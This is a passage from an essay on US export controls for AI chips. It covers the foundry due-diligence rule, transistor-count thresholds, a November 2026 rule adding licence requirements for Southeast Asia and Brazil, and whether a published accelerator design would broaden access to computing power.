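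People have used these designs mainly for teaching, research and small devices. Nobody is publicly known to have built an accelerator near the export threshold from a fully published design. This is weak evidence about what would happen if Nvidia published its best chip, since no company has published a comparable design.

### Why the controls moved to the foundry

Huawei's dealings with TSMC are better evidence. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has designed its own AI accelerators, called Ascend. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that chips TSMC had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo, turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that Huawei had used Sophgo as a front to obtain millions of Ascend chips from TSMC. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. If Moolenaar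 is right, Huawei already had a design worth making and went to great trouble to get it made.

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with what lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Until then, a foundry depended heavily on what its customer said about a chip's performance, and the Bureau concluded that some customers would misstate it. Some contracts forbade the foundry to analyse the design file, and even when it could read the file, it might struggle to work out how fast the chip would be. The Bureau therefore decided to rely on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which manufacturers can verify.

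Under the rule, officials presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process is an advanced chip for data centres. The foundry or packaging company must treat it as one for licensing purposes unless one of these conditions is met:

1. The chip's designer is "approved", meaning that the government has vetted it, or "authorized". Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agree to let the foundry report on them to the Bureau.
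2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

The limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for products without high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has 80 billion. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple, Boeing and Tesla, and the list of approved packaging companies had 24.

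The publication exclusion does not help a foundry's customer with any of this. A company that downloaded a lawful, public accelerator design and took it to TSMC would face the same presumption as one that had designed the chip itself, because the rule applies to the chip. Only a few companies can make chips this advanced, and the Bureau said it made foundries do the reporting because this small group can help check a much larger group of designers.

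For more than a year it was unclear how much of the rule still applied. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a second rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which had created the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware mistakenly reports that the announcement was about the first rule. Without the worldwide requirement, a presumption that a chip was advanced had no clear effect on shipments to countries where advanced chips needed no licence. Moolenaar complained about this ambiguity in his letter.

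But the Bureau of Industry and Security had not abandoned the rule. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (April 2026) gave designers in Taiwan and the listed countries until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status. After that date, a company that has applied counts as authorized for only 180 days. The Bureau expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

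### The rule of 19 November 2026

In November 2026 the government settled part of the question with a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as well as to countries that were already restricted. The rule also removes two of the three ways designers in those countries could overcome the presumption.

이 (2026) explains the change in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a Korean trade newspaper. If a designer or its ultimate parent company is in one of the five countries, or in China, Russia or another country of concern, only approved or authorized status now overcomes the presumption. A transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company is no longer enough. A Singaporean chip start-up, for example, would need the government's approval, or its foundry would need a licence to ship the chips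 to Singapore, even if they were far too small to train a large AI model.

That is a heavy burden on firms making ordinary chips with modern processes. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies it as giving the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Samsung and five other Korean companies are on the list of approved packagers, and the newspaper expects them to lose business. American controls on manufacturing therefore affect Korean factories too.

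Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the politics behind the rule, which came out days after Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive and amid reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have gone to China. The Commerce Department put the rule into force without asking for comments first, as it did with the 1996 encryption rule. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

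The rule's restriction on chips for data centres adds a control after manufacture. It applies when the exporter knows that a data centre will give companies based in China or another embargoed country computing power with a combined performance score above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this narrows the Bureau's 2009 position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it. Someone can therefore read about a published design without facing any controls, but may face them when making the chip, shipping it, or using it at scale.

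### How much a published design would change

For most readers, a published accelerator design would be a very good textbook. A university could teach from it, and a start-up could borrow ideas for a smaller chip. Companies such as AMD and Google, which already have approved status and orders at TSMC, could use it to improve their own products if the owner's patents allowed. Publication would not greatly change who has access to AI computing power, because the same few factories would still make the chips.

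A country with its own foundries could get more out of a published design, and China is the obvious case. Chinese factories can make accelerators, but not enough of them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. Chinese factories were expected to make fewer than half as many comparable chips that year, or under 500,000.

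A shortage of factory capacity makes good designs more valuable to China in one respect, because a country that can make only a fixed number of chips needs to get more computing power out of each one. If Chinese factories made 400,000 accelerators a year and a published design made each one 20% faster, the gain would be equivalent to 80,000 extra chips a year. That would be useful, but it is less than a tenth of the number of H200s that American policy might allow China to buy.

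Even that gain is uncertain, because Chinese engineers already have capable designs and would have to redo the layout for a less advanced process, which could cancel out some of the improvement. Tang and Tran write that the H200's advantages over Huawei's chips include more mature software, better networking across large clusters, and more computing per watt. A published chip design might help with networking and computing per watt, but it would not supply the software. The design would matter more if China's factories caught up, because design would then account for more of the remaining gap.

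Instructions for running an advanced manufacturing process would give readers more than a chip design would, because manufacturing is the scarce step. Foundries and toolmakers guard that knowledge at least as closely as Nvidia guards its designs. It would also be hard to publish in a usable form, because much of it is in the skills of their engineers and the settings of their machines.

Publishing part of a chip's design could be useful on its own. Tang and Tran describe software that Nvidia has developed to show which country some of its chips are in, which could help officials find smuggled ones. Nvidia says it cannot use the software to switch a chip off. Foreign buyers have little reason to trust an American company's claim about this, and publishing the relevant circuits and code would let them check it. They would still have to trust that the chip they bought matched the published design,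 which is very hard to confirm once the circuits are sealed inside a package. EFF's readers could avoid that problem by ordering their own chips made from the VHDL in the book.
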